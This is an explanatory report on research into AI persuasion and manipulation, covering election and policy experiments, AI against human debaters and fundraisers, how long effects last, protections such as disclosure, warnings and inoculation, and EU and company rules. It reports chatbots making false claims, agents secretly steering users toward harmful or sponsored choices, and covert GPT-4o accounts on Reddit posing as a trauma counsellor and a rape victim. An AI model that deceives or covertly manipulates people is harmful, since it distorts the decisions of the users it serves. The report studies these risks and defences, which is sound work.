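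Inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccurate claims probably appeared because a model pushed to keep producing facts runs short of good ones. It is still hard to call the method rational persuasion. A person can in principle inspect every claim, but nobody can check 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation. Even if all of them were true, they would all support the same side.

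### Voters in three countries

In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on a harder subject, people's choice of candidate in a national election. Participants talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. The American experiment took place two months before the 2024 presidential election and had more than 2,300 participants. Conversations lasted about six minutes.

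According to The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The chatbot supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* attributes the larger shift to Harris's supporters instead, but an AFP report in Vanguard also says that Trump's supporters moved almost 4 points.

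Opposition supporters moved by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai report that the effects also reached double digits in a separate experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years and may have had firmer views of him than of a ballot proposal.

David Rand, a senior author of the research, told AFP that about one in 25 participants in the United States changed their voting intention, compared with about one in ten in Canada and Poland. Even the smaller figure is well above the usual estimate for an advertisement. But it measures what people said they intended straight after a conversation they had agreed to have, not how they voted.

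Chatbots were most persuasive when they discussed policy and gave specific evidence, and much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told both sides' chatbots to be truthful. Rand suggests that the models learned this pattern from their training data.

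### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Comparing conversational AI with advertisements mixes the effect of AI with the effect of having a conversation. To separate the two, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people hold text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

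The AI systems were more persuasive than the humans in every comparison. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift compared with a chat about something neutral | AI's lead |
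|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them, saw how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and could look up what the system would have written in their place. The coaching seems to have helped a little at most, since chance could explain their improvement.

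Limiting the AI system made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a given time. The experiment's rules may also explain some of the lead, because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text. A campaign worker could normally paste in a prepared answer.

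People were bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether people felt they had been lied to (correlation 0.05), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. This doesn't show that anyone ended up with a worse opinion, because the policy questions had no right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions, which do have right answers. Their AI persuader was more persuasive than paid humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, so it raised quiz takers' earnings in the first case and lowered them in the second.

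In the last of the four experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 fundraisers from a British company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI system's increase was about three times the fundraisers' increase. That ratio is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the fundraisers' increase runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI system's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain.

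By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders. Across seven studies with 17,422 people, the standardised effect was 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. But results varied considerably between studies. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message, where being able to answer quickly and at length is no help. The average fairly summarises research up to May 2025, but it is a poor guide to newer models in live conversation.

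### How much is left later

Most of the effect on opinions fades within a month. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect on American voters did. The effects lasted longer than many psychologists would have expected, and their persistence makes it unlikely that people were only being polite to the researchers.

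Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 study again after five to ten months, with a median of ten. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to tell apart from zero. In the charity experiment, people received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

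The fading appears to slow down. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the 2026 experiments found around 14%. These figures come from different experiments, and the 1.9 points could be as low as 0.4 or as high as 3.3, but even 0.4 is far more than a steady 60% monthly loss would leave. Perhaps people soon forget most of what they heard but remember one or two arguments.

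In an election, the timing of a persuasive conversation may matter more than how long its effect lasts. A conversation in May would have lost most of its effect by November, while one in the last week before the vote would keep most of it. The effects of conversations against conspiracy theories lasted better, with no sign of fading after two months. Those conversations dealt with a particular factual belief, which people may have less reason to revise than a general attitude to a policy.

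### The main effects side by side

The next table lists the main results from this and earlier sections. "Points" are percentage points when the outcome is a share of people, and points on a 100-point scale when it is a rating.

| Influence | Outcome | Compared with | Size | How long it lasted | Decision quality measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact | Vote in a US general election | No contact | About 0 | – | No |
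| One political ad | Rating of a candidate | Car insurance ad | About 1 point | Measured at once | No |
| Government nudges, mostly letters and emails | Take-up | No nudge | 1.4 points | One decision | No |
| "Saved" wording in the disease problem | Chose the sure option | "Die" wording | 50 points | One decision | No |
| Aggressive sign-up screens | Accepted a paid plan | Plain buttons | 31 points | One decision | Indirectly, through indifference to price |
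| Filtered numbers | Expected pay for estimates | Missing numbers filled in | €3.99 less | One session | Yes |
| Watching CNN instead of Fox | Put violent protesters ahead of the coronavirus | Usual viewing | 11 points lower | Views mostly back after two months | No |
| Ranked feed on X | Prioritised issues Republicans emphasised | Newest-first feed | About 5 points | Measured after seven weeks | No |
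| Rewards set by an adversary | Chose the target square | An even split | 20 points | 100 choices | No |
| Adviser with a hidden aim | Moved to a harmful financial option | Neutral adviser | 33 points | One session | Yes |
| Chatbot selling sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Chatbot with neutral descriptions | 34 points | One session | Indirectly, through who kept the book |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund | Chose the better fund | No advice | 29 points lower | One session | Yes |
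| Wrong answers to puzzles | Answered correctly | No chatbot | 14 points lower | One session | Yes |
| AI agent advising analysts | Chose a given method | Agent favouring the other method | 72 points | One session | No |
| Personal details given to a chatbot | Agreement with a policy | Same chatbots without them | 0.4 points | Measured at once | No |
| Evidence against a conspiracy theory | Belief in the theory | Unrelated chat | About 20% lower | At least two months | Mostly, since the theories were generally false |
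| Chatbot supporting a US candidate | Support for the candidate | Random assignment to either side's chatbot | 2–3 points | A third left after a month | No |
| Chatbots on British policies, 2025 | Agreement with a policy | No persuasive chat | 9 points | About 40% left after a month (GPT-4o) | No |
| Chatbots on British policies, 2026 | Agreement with a policy | Neutral chat | 13 points | 2 points left after about ten months | No |
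| Fundraising chatbot | Donation from a £1 bonus | Neutral chat | 21 pence | Not detectable after 4.5 months | No |

The effects in the table can't be ranked directly because they use different comparisons. The analysts' figure is the largest, at 72 points, but it compares an agent arguing for a method with an agent arguing against it. Compared with an agent that had no influence, the effect is 36 points. Misleading advice about funds lowered good choices by 29 points compared with no advice, but the difference grows to 53 points when the comparison is with advice from the same chatbot promoting the better fund.

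Persuasion rates, which adjust for different starting points, are about 2% for the letters and, with the neutral adviser as the baseline, about 46% for both the misleading fund adviser and the adviser with a hidden aim. Gosnell's registration card had a much lower rate, 13%, but it had to get people to go and register, while the advisers only had to change a choice people were already making on a screen.

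Points on an opinion scale are even harder to convert, because an average can hide large shifts in a few people. Larger shifts in opinion also don't reliably mean more action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But across their experiments, with 14,779 participants, they found no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

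The last column shows that most of the political studies measured only whether people's views changed, not the quality of their decisions. The experiments that did measure decision quality found substantial harm, but they mostly gave people false, filtered or one-sided information about a question with a known answer. A political conversation with a similar effect doesn't necessarily do similar harm, since a voter who moves 10 points after hearing good arguments may have improved their view.

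### Why laboratory effects may shrink

Nearly every large effect in the table comes from people who had agreed to pay attention. In the 2026 British experiments, participants earned about £12 an hour and talked for a median of 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long discussing rail policy with a stranger. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them.

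Experiments also usually leave out opposing messages. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that two opposing ways of framing an issue tended to cancel out when they were equally strong. If both parties in an election used the same chatbot on the same voters, most of the 13 points would probably cancel out too, leaving only the effect of any difference in quality or reach between the two sides. Rivals can also attack the source's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive to people who had been led to see it as politically biased.

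Low stakes may also make people easier to persuade, as in the index fund experiment. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) doubts that we can learn much about ordinary donations from people giving away part of a £1 bonus. However, confidence frauds work even though the victims' savings are at stake.

Weak opinions may explain some of the largest political effects. The 2025 experiments deliberately included policies with moderate public support, and the debaters in 2026 picked issues on which they expected to be persuasive. In those experiments, the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. This difference is too small for knowledge alone to reduce the effects to the level of an advertisement. Strong party loyalty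 might, which would help explain why campaign contact seems to do so little in general elections.

Laboratory experiments can also understate what a persuader could do, because they have to be ethical. Linch describes a covert test on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Researchers in Zurich secretly added accounts run by GPT-4o, which did better than about 98% of ordinary users at changing people's minds. The accounts used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape victim. This is evidence that AI persuasion can work outside a paid survey, but people on that forum had asked for opposing arguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention.

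### The missing effects

If AI systems persuade better than the best human campaigners, their influence should be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it in politics and on social media and found almost none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans, who lost badly, spent about 90% of that. In key races they did about four points worse than the polls had predicted, whereas a late swing caused by their advertisements should have made them do better.

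The spending figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiments found that chatbots gain much of their advantage from conversation, which AI-generated advertisements don't offer. A swing of less than a point would also be too small to distinguish from other causes of polling error. The election result counts against the idea that AI has made political advertising dramatically more powerful, but few of the experiments suggested that it had.

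Tadepalli's figures on campaign chatbots are more relevant. One campaign used chatbots to text with voters, and only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies, and 170 to 340 people would stay engaged for at least an hour.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Texted | 100,000 |
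| Replied | 1,700 |
| Stayed engaged for an hour or more | 170–340 |
| Changed their vote, if one in 25 of all who replied did so | 68 |
| Changed their vote, if one in ten of all who replied did so | 170 |

The last two rows use the switching rates that Rand reported for the United States and for Canada and Poland. Even at the higher rate, the campaign changes fewer than two votes for every 1,000 people it texts. Even if the persuasion rate among people who talk to the chatbot is higher than any advertisement's, the campaign will gain very little, much as Fox News had a modest effect on whole towns. The difference in attention is enough to explain most of the gap between the experiments and this campaign.

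Low cost could make up for some of this. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million would persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The difference would help in a close race but is far too small to take over public opinion.

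Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on groups that had used its models for propaganda, none of the five operations had reached a sizeable real audience, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch.

Linch considers the same conflict between experiments and everyday life, and estimates that current AI systems are somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. The estimate covers a much wider set of skills than winning a text conversation, including building relationships and shaping what a whole society considers normal. It relies mainly on the absence of visible effects, so it is reliable only if we would notice those effects.

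### Influence that would be hard to see

Tadepalli looked mostly at public settings, but much AI persuasion would happen in private. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and they start those conversations themselves. A chatbot that people already use and trust doesn't have to win their attention, which removes the main obstacle in the texting example.

Suppose that a fifth of voters regularly ask a chatbot about politics, and that it leans the same way with all of them. If it changes the votes of one in 25 of them, then 0.8% of all voters switch and the gap between the two candidates changes by 1.6 points, which would decide a close election. But nobody could detect the change by comparing the results with the polls, because the polls in the 2026 midterms missed by more than twice as much for other reasons. There would also be no obvious control group, since people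 who use chatbots differ from people who don't.

Repetition might add to the effect. The experiments in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* used simulated search results, a simulated Twitter feed and a simulated voice assistant. In them, repeated exposure to content with the same bias produced increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences. The shifts probably couldn't keep growing for long. If each monthly conversation moved someone 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one, the total just after a conversation would approach

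$$\frac{10}{1-0.4} \approx 17 \text{ points}$$

and would fall back to about 7 before the next. This assumes that each conversation works as well as the last, although people may get bored with the same arguments. Under these assumptions, repetition does more to keep an effect alive than to make it enormous.

Confidence frauds show that long private conversations can do great damage outside a laboratory. But we know about these frauds because victims noticed their money was gone and some complained. A voter whose priorities have drifted has no such loss to report, and may think the new view was their own idea, as many of the analysts did.

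This reply explains how large effects could exist without anyone noticing them, but it isn't evidence that they do. The same argument could be used to defend almost any claim about hidden influence, so it needs a test. A company that runs a chatbot could randomly give some consenting users a version trained to present both sides of political questions, and survey both groups every few months for a year. If the two groups' opinions stayed similar, that would be good evidence that the ordinary version was not shifting its users' opinions on those issues. It would be weak evidence about a version deliberately built to persuade.

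## What helps people resist

A message changes what someone does only if they take it in, accept it without much objection and act on it. Protections can work at any of these steps, and some help even people who never notice the manipulation.

### Arguing back

When people object to a message, they think of reasons for their own view, and those reasons make them harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on whether people do this less with AI. Participants discussed a matter of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who argued against their view. Some thought the partner was an AI chatbot and others thought it was a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and were more easily persuaded.

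The AI partner's advantage likely arises because people see little point in arguing with something they can't convince. In pilot studies, many described an AI system's position as fixed or hard-coded. Tomaino reports that the advantage shrank when researchers told participants the AI could change its mind, or asked them to try to persuade it. It also shrank when participants read a one-way message, which they couldn't answer regardless of who wrote it.

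This may not happen with every subject. Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that conversations arguing against conspiracy theories worked about equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person. Those conversations relied on specific facts, which are harder to argue with than opinions about exercise.

Arguing with a chatbot also gives it another chance to persuade the user. MIT Sloan reports that when Boston Consulting Group staff challenged a model's answer to a business problem, the model defended the answer more strongly. MIT Sloan advises people to check AI answers outside the chat.

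### Labels, warnings and disclosure

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure users know when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether telling people this makes them harder to persuade. They asked 1,500 British adults to discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and randomly varied what participants saw on the screen.

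| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone who saw only the label remembered it, but they learned almost nothing new from it, because at least 98% of people knew they had been talking to a chatbot even without a label. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. People who read it argued back more, but they weren't significantly angrier and didn't leave the conversation sooner.

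A vaguer warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told Americans that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 people, warnings reduced how much the chatbots changed people's political attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The reduction was 1.8 points in the first experiment, on housing policy, and just over 3 points in the second, on 15 other questions. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference.

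A more detailed system had a larger effect. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from an AI agent that secretly promoted a harmful belief, for example by encouraging risky decisions with money. After the agent's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw tags on its manipulative replies and could click a tag to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive. The beliefs of people who saw the tags moved 3.3 points towards the agent's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't. Some of that gap could come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since they had read that the agent was manipulating them.

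The tags were accurate because the researchers had the agent record its tactic before writing each reply. A real manipulator wouldn't provide that record. Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone. Their automatic detector matched human judgements little better than chance, and the two human judges agreed with each other only moderately.

Disclosure has worked less well in shopping and finance. Warnings and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the steering in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, and a warning about the bank's bonus had no measurable effect on which index fund people chose. A likely reason is that people choosing between unfamiliar products have no existing opinion to fall back on if they distrust the chatbot, as they would on a subject like immigration.

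Persuaders may also adapt to disclosure. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in 2005 that human advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and that the people they advised didn't discount it enough. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had no information about what people had seen, so it couldn't compensate.

### The AI Watchdog experiment

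Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared advance training with warnings during the conversation. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation on social media with a chatbot. Each person saw 28 replies, and the researchers had scripted manipulation into ten of them. Each of five kinds appeared once in each task:

- flattering the user
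- favouring one brand or product
- claiming human experiences, such as remembering the smell of bread
- slipping in a subject the user hadn't raised
- encouraging something unhealthy or careless

After each manipulative reply, people chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any reply they thought was manipulative.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no protection. Two groups read a briefing about the five kinds of manipulation before starting, and one of these also wrote an example. For the other two, an animated dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation, and asked a question to make the person reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

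| Protection | Manipulative replies flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a typed reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning significantly reduced how often people followed the manipulative suggestions, but it didn't lead them to flag more manipulation or report more awareness of it afterwards. Overall, 80% of participants flagged none of the ten replies. Low awareness in the later survey suggests that many didn't notice the manipulation, though some may have noticed it and not bothered to flag it.

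Recognising manipulation also didn't guarantee resistance. People flagged claims of human experience more often than any other kind, but followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. The DISARM participants resisted without saying much about it. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives.

Following a suggestion wasn't always a mistake, since a chatbot can flatter someone and still recommend a good museum. The clearest test of judgement was a choice between two real hotels. The chatbot warmly described the hotel that cost more and had a lower Google rating, and gave the other a single plain sentence. Half of the unprotected group (about 15 of 30 people) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% (about four of 30) of those who saw dismissable warnings.

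The study was too small to show that requiring a typed reply weakened the warning, because the difference between the two warning groups could be due to chance. It also doesn't show whether the briefings helped. People who got the dismissable warning each saw about nine correct warnings and four false alarms, judged against the script. The warnings may therefore have made people more cautious in general, which would also make them follow good suggestions less often. The main measure can't rule this out because it counted only choices that followed manipulation.

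### Training before the message arrives

The briefings were a form of inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened example of manipulation so that they can resist the real thing later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. A trainer might show people a false choice between two extreme policies and explain the trick, hoping they will reject similar false choices afterwards.

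In the largest field trial, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation as YouTube advertisements, reaching about 5.4 million people. They asked a sample of viewers and a control group to identify a manipulative technique. About 22,000 people answered, and those who had seen a video were right about 5 percentage points more often. This is good evidence that an advertisement can teach people to recognise a manipulative technique, but the trial didn't measure whether they resisted it.

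Recognising a trick may not improve judgement. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 people in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at spotting it, but better at telling true from false only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This makes sense because an emotional headline can be true.

The protection also fades. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) followed 11,759 people across five experiments and found that text or video training could still work after a month, while the effects of games faded sooner. People who remembered the training better were more resistant, and reminders slowed the fading. A single school lesson is therefore unlikely to protect someone for years, and a platform would need to repeat its training often.

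### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when, for example, they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. However, *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three methods of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

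Giving an answer before seeing advice doesn't fully protect people's judgement. Most analysts in the Claude Code experiment who had already stated a preference still gave it up when the agent disagreed. Paying people for accuracy didn't clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice either.

A prompt that directs attention to what is missing, as Enke's reminder about the hidden numbers did, may help more than a general instruction to think carefully. Similarly, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) found that car experts relied less on an anchor when they had to think of reasons why it might be wrong. Someone comparing loans could ask what the adviser has left out, but they would still need a way to find the answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which explanations from an AI system reduced reliance on its wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone.

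### Hearing the other side and waiting

The opposing case directly counters one-sided information, but people can dismiss it. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 Americans made a choice about a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner. When a chatbot agreed with them, their confidence rose. When it disagreed, their confidence didn't fall significantly, but they saw the chatbot as more machine-like and were less interested in using it for similar problems.

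These dilemmas had no right answer, so refusing to reconsider wasn't necessarily a mistake. Opposing evidence has worked much better on factual subjects, as the conversations that challenged conspiracy theories show. A company that wants a chatbot to correct people's mistakes probably has to let it disagree and also give it specific evidence.

Waiting at the last step, between accepting a message and acting on it, could help people resist. Research on political persuasion suggests this, since most of the effect disappeared within a month without any warning or training. But waiting is less useful if the person believes something false and hears nothing to correct it. For example, an investor who has misunderstood a fund's charges will probably still misunderstand them a week later.

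No published experiment seems to have tested whether a waiting period helps people resist persuasion by a chatbot. EU law gives shoppers 14 days to cancel most online purchases. Jeff Sovern, an American law professor, surveyed businesses about similar rights in 2014 and found that customers rarely used them. Many customers may have been happy with what they bought, but people can also forget to cancel or feel committed to their choice. British banks can delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they suspect fraud, which doesn't rely on the customer to change their mind. A fraudster can use those hours to send more messages, so the delay works best if the bank also puts the customer in touch with somebody independent.

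### When caution blocks good evidence

A protection that makes people reject everything would stop manipulation but also stop them from learning. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning lowered trust in AI by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance. This is reassuring, but they didn't test whether the warning also made people resist accurate, useful arguments.

After learning that the agent had manipulated them, the DISARM participants trusted AI in general less, whether or not they had seen the tags. Those who had seen the tags had a larger drop in their belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind. This loss of trust might be a sensible response to one bad experience, but it could also make them reject a good adviser.

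The wider research on misinformation is divided over whether attempts to counter it improve people's judgement or only make them more suspicious. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) found in three countries that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false stories, but also in true ones. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found that players became more suspicious in general but no better at telling true from false. A later analysis of 33 inoculation experiments with 37,075 people, which *AI Watchdog* cites, found that inoculation improved judgement without causing general distrust. The later analysis covers many more people. However, most of the evidence on both sides concerns headlines and posts, so it may not apply to conversations.

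The index fund experiment shows how much this matters. A helpful chatbot raised correct choices by $g = 23.5$ percentage points compared with no advice, and a misleading one lowered them by $l = 29.3$ points. Suppose a warning weakened every chatbot's influence by the same fraction $k$, and a share $p$ of chatbots were misleading. The warning would change correct choices by

$$k\,[\,p\,l-(1-p)\,g\,]$$

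The warning, however strong, would do more good than harm only if the share of misleading chatbots, $p$, were above $g/(g+l)$, or about 45%. To help when most advice is sound, a warning has to make people more suspicious of bad advice than of good.

An experiment could test this by giving people either an honest or a misleading adviser and warning a random half of each group. None of the three experiments on warnings and disclosure in chatbot conversations used this design, because their chatbots always tried to persuade people.

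### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Its main test has four parts:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

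A separate clause covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The ban can apply even if a company didn't intend the manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation.

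Enforcement started slowly. At the end of 2025, several countries still hadn't appointed the authorities they needed, and no authority had announced a fine under the manipulation ban.

### Two companies, two decisions

AI companies also set their own limits. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it tracks in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model would reach the framework's threshold for this capability if people could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that November, Google concluded that the model hadn't reached the threshold.

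King called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026 and noted that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company was still working out how to test manipulation ethically when more is at stake.

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk in April 2025. Its 2023 Preparedness Framework, a similar policy, had listed persuasion as one of four main risks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's written persuasion just inside the "medium" level. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks only dangers that meet several conditions, including that the harm be severe and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

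The effects of political persuasion mostly fade, and no experiment has shown it causing a sudden catastrophe, so it fits poorly in a policy designed for such events. But some confidence frauds cause losses that victims never recover, and a slow shift in opinion could do serious damage if it affected enough people. With persuasion removed from the list, no fixed level of persuasive ability would require the company to act.

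### Proving significant harm

An experiment can provide good evidence for some parts of the European test but not others.

| What the law asks | What an experiment can show | What remains hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system use a manipulative technique? | The instructions and the conversation | Whether a subtle remark counts, since trained judges disagree |
| Did it impair an informed decision? | Errors on questions with a known answer | Impairment when people choose by their own priorities |
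| Would the person have decided differently? | The difference between randomly assigned groups | Which individuals would have |
| Did it cause significant harm? | Small losses | Serious losses, which researchers can't ethically cause |

The third part is easier for a group than for one person. In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot was persuasive, compared with 26.8% when it described the books neutrally. If persuasion didn't put anyone off sponsored books, then 56% of the people who chose one with the persuasive chatbot would have chosen differently with neutral descriptions. A regulator could use this as evidence against the company, but an individual buyer couldn't prove that they were among the 56%.

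The fourth part is the most difficult, because the experiments with the clearest errors involved only pennies. In an invented example, a bank's chatbot advises 100,000 customers and misleads 29 in 100, the same rate as in the index fund experiment. If each misled customer loses £500, the total is £14.5 million, although few of them would call their own loss severe. The law covers significant harm to a group as well as to one person, so the total could count. To prove the harm, a regulator would need the bank's records, preferably including a comparison with customers who got neutral advice.

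The test is hardest to apply to influence on priorities. If a chatbot made a million voters care slightly more about crime, no voter would have lost money. A regulator would therefore have to show that the change in priorities was itself harmful, and there is no agreed standard for that.

Rules about consent or disclosure avoid much of this difficulty. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US government claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. It didn't admit wrongdoing. The case relied partly on a law that requires sellers to get informed consent before charging for a subscription, so the government could point to the sign-up screens as evidence.

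For political chatbots, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor. A campaign would have to disclose what its chatbot was trying to achieve, even if no one could prove harm. They want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could lie about its aim. People might also trust a chatbot more if the campaign disclosed nothing, much as buyers in the disclosure experiments were too trusting of sellers who stayed silent.
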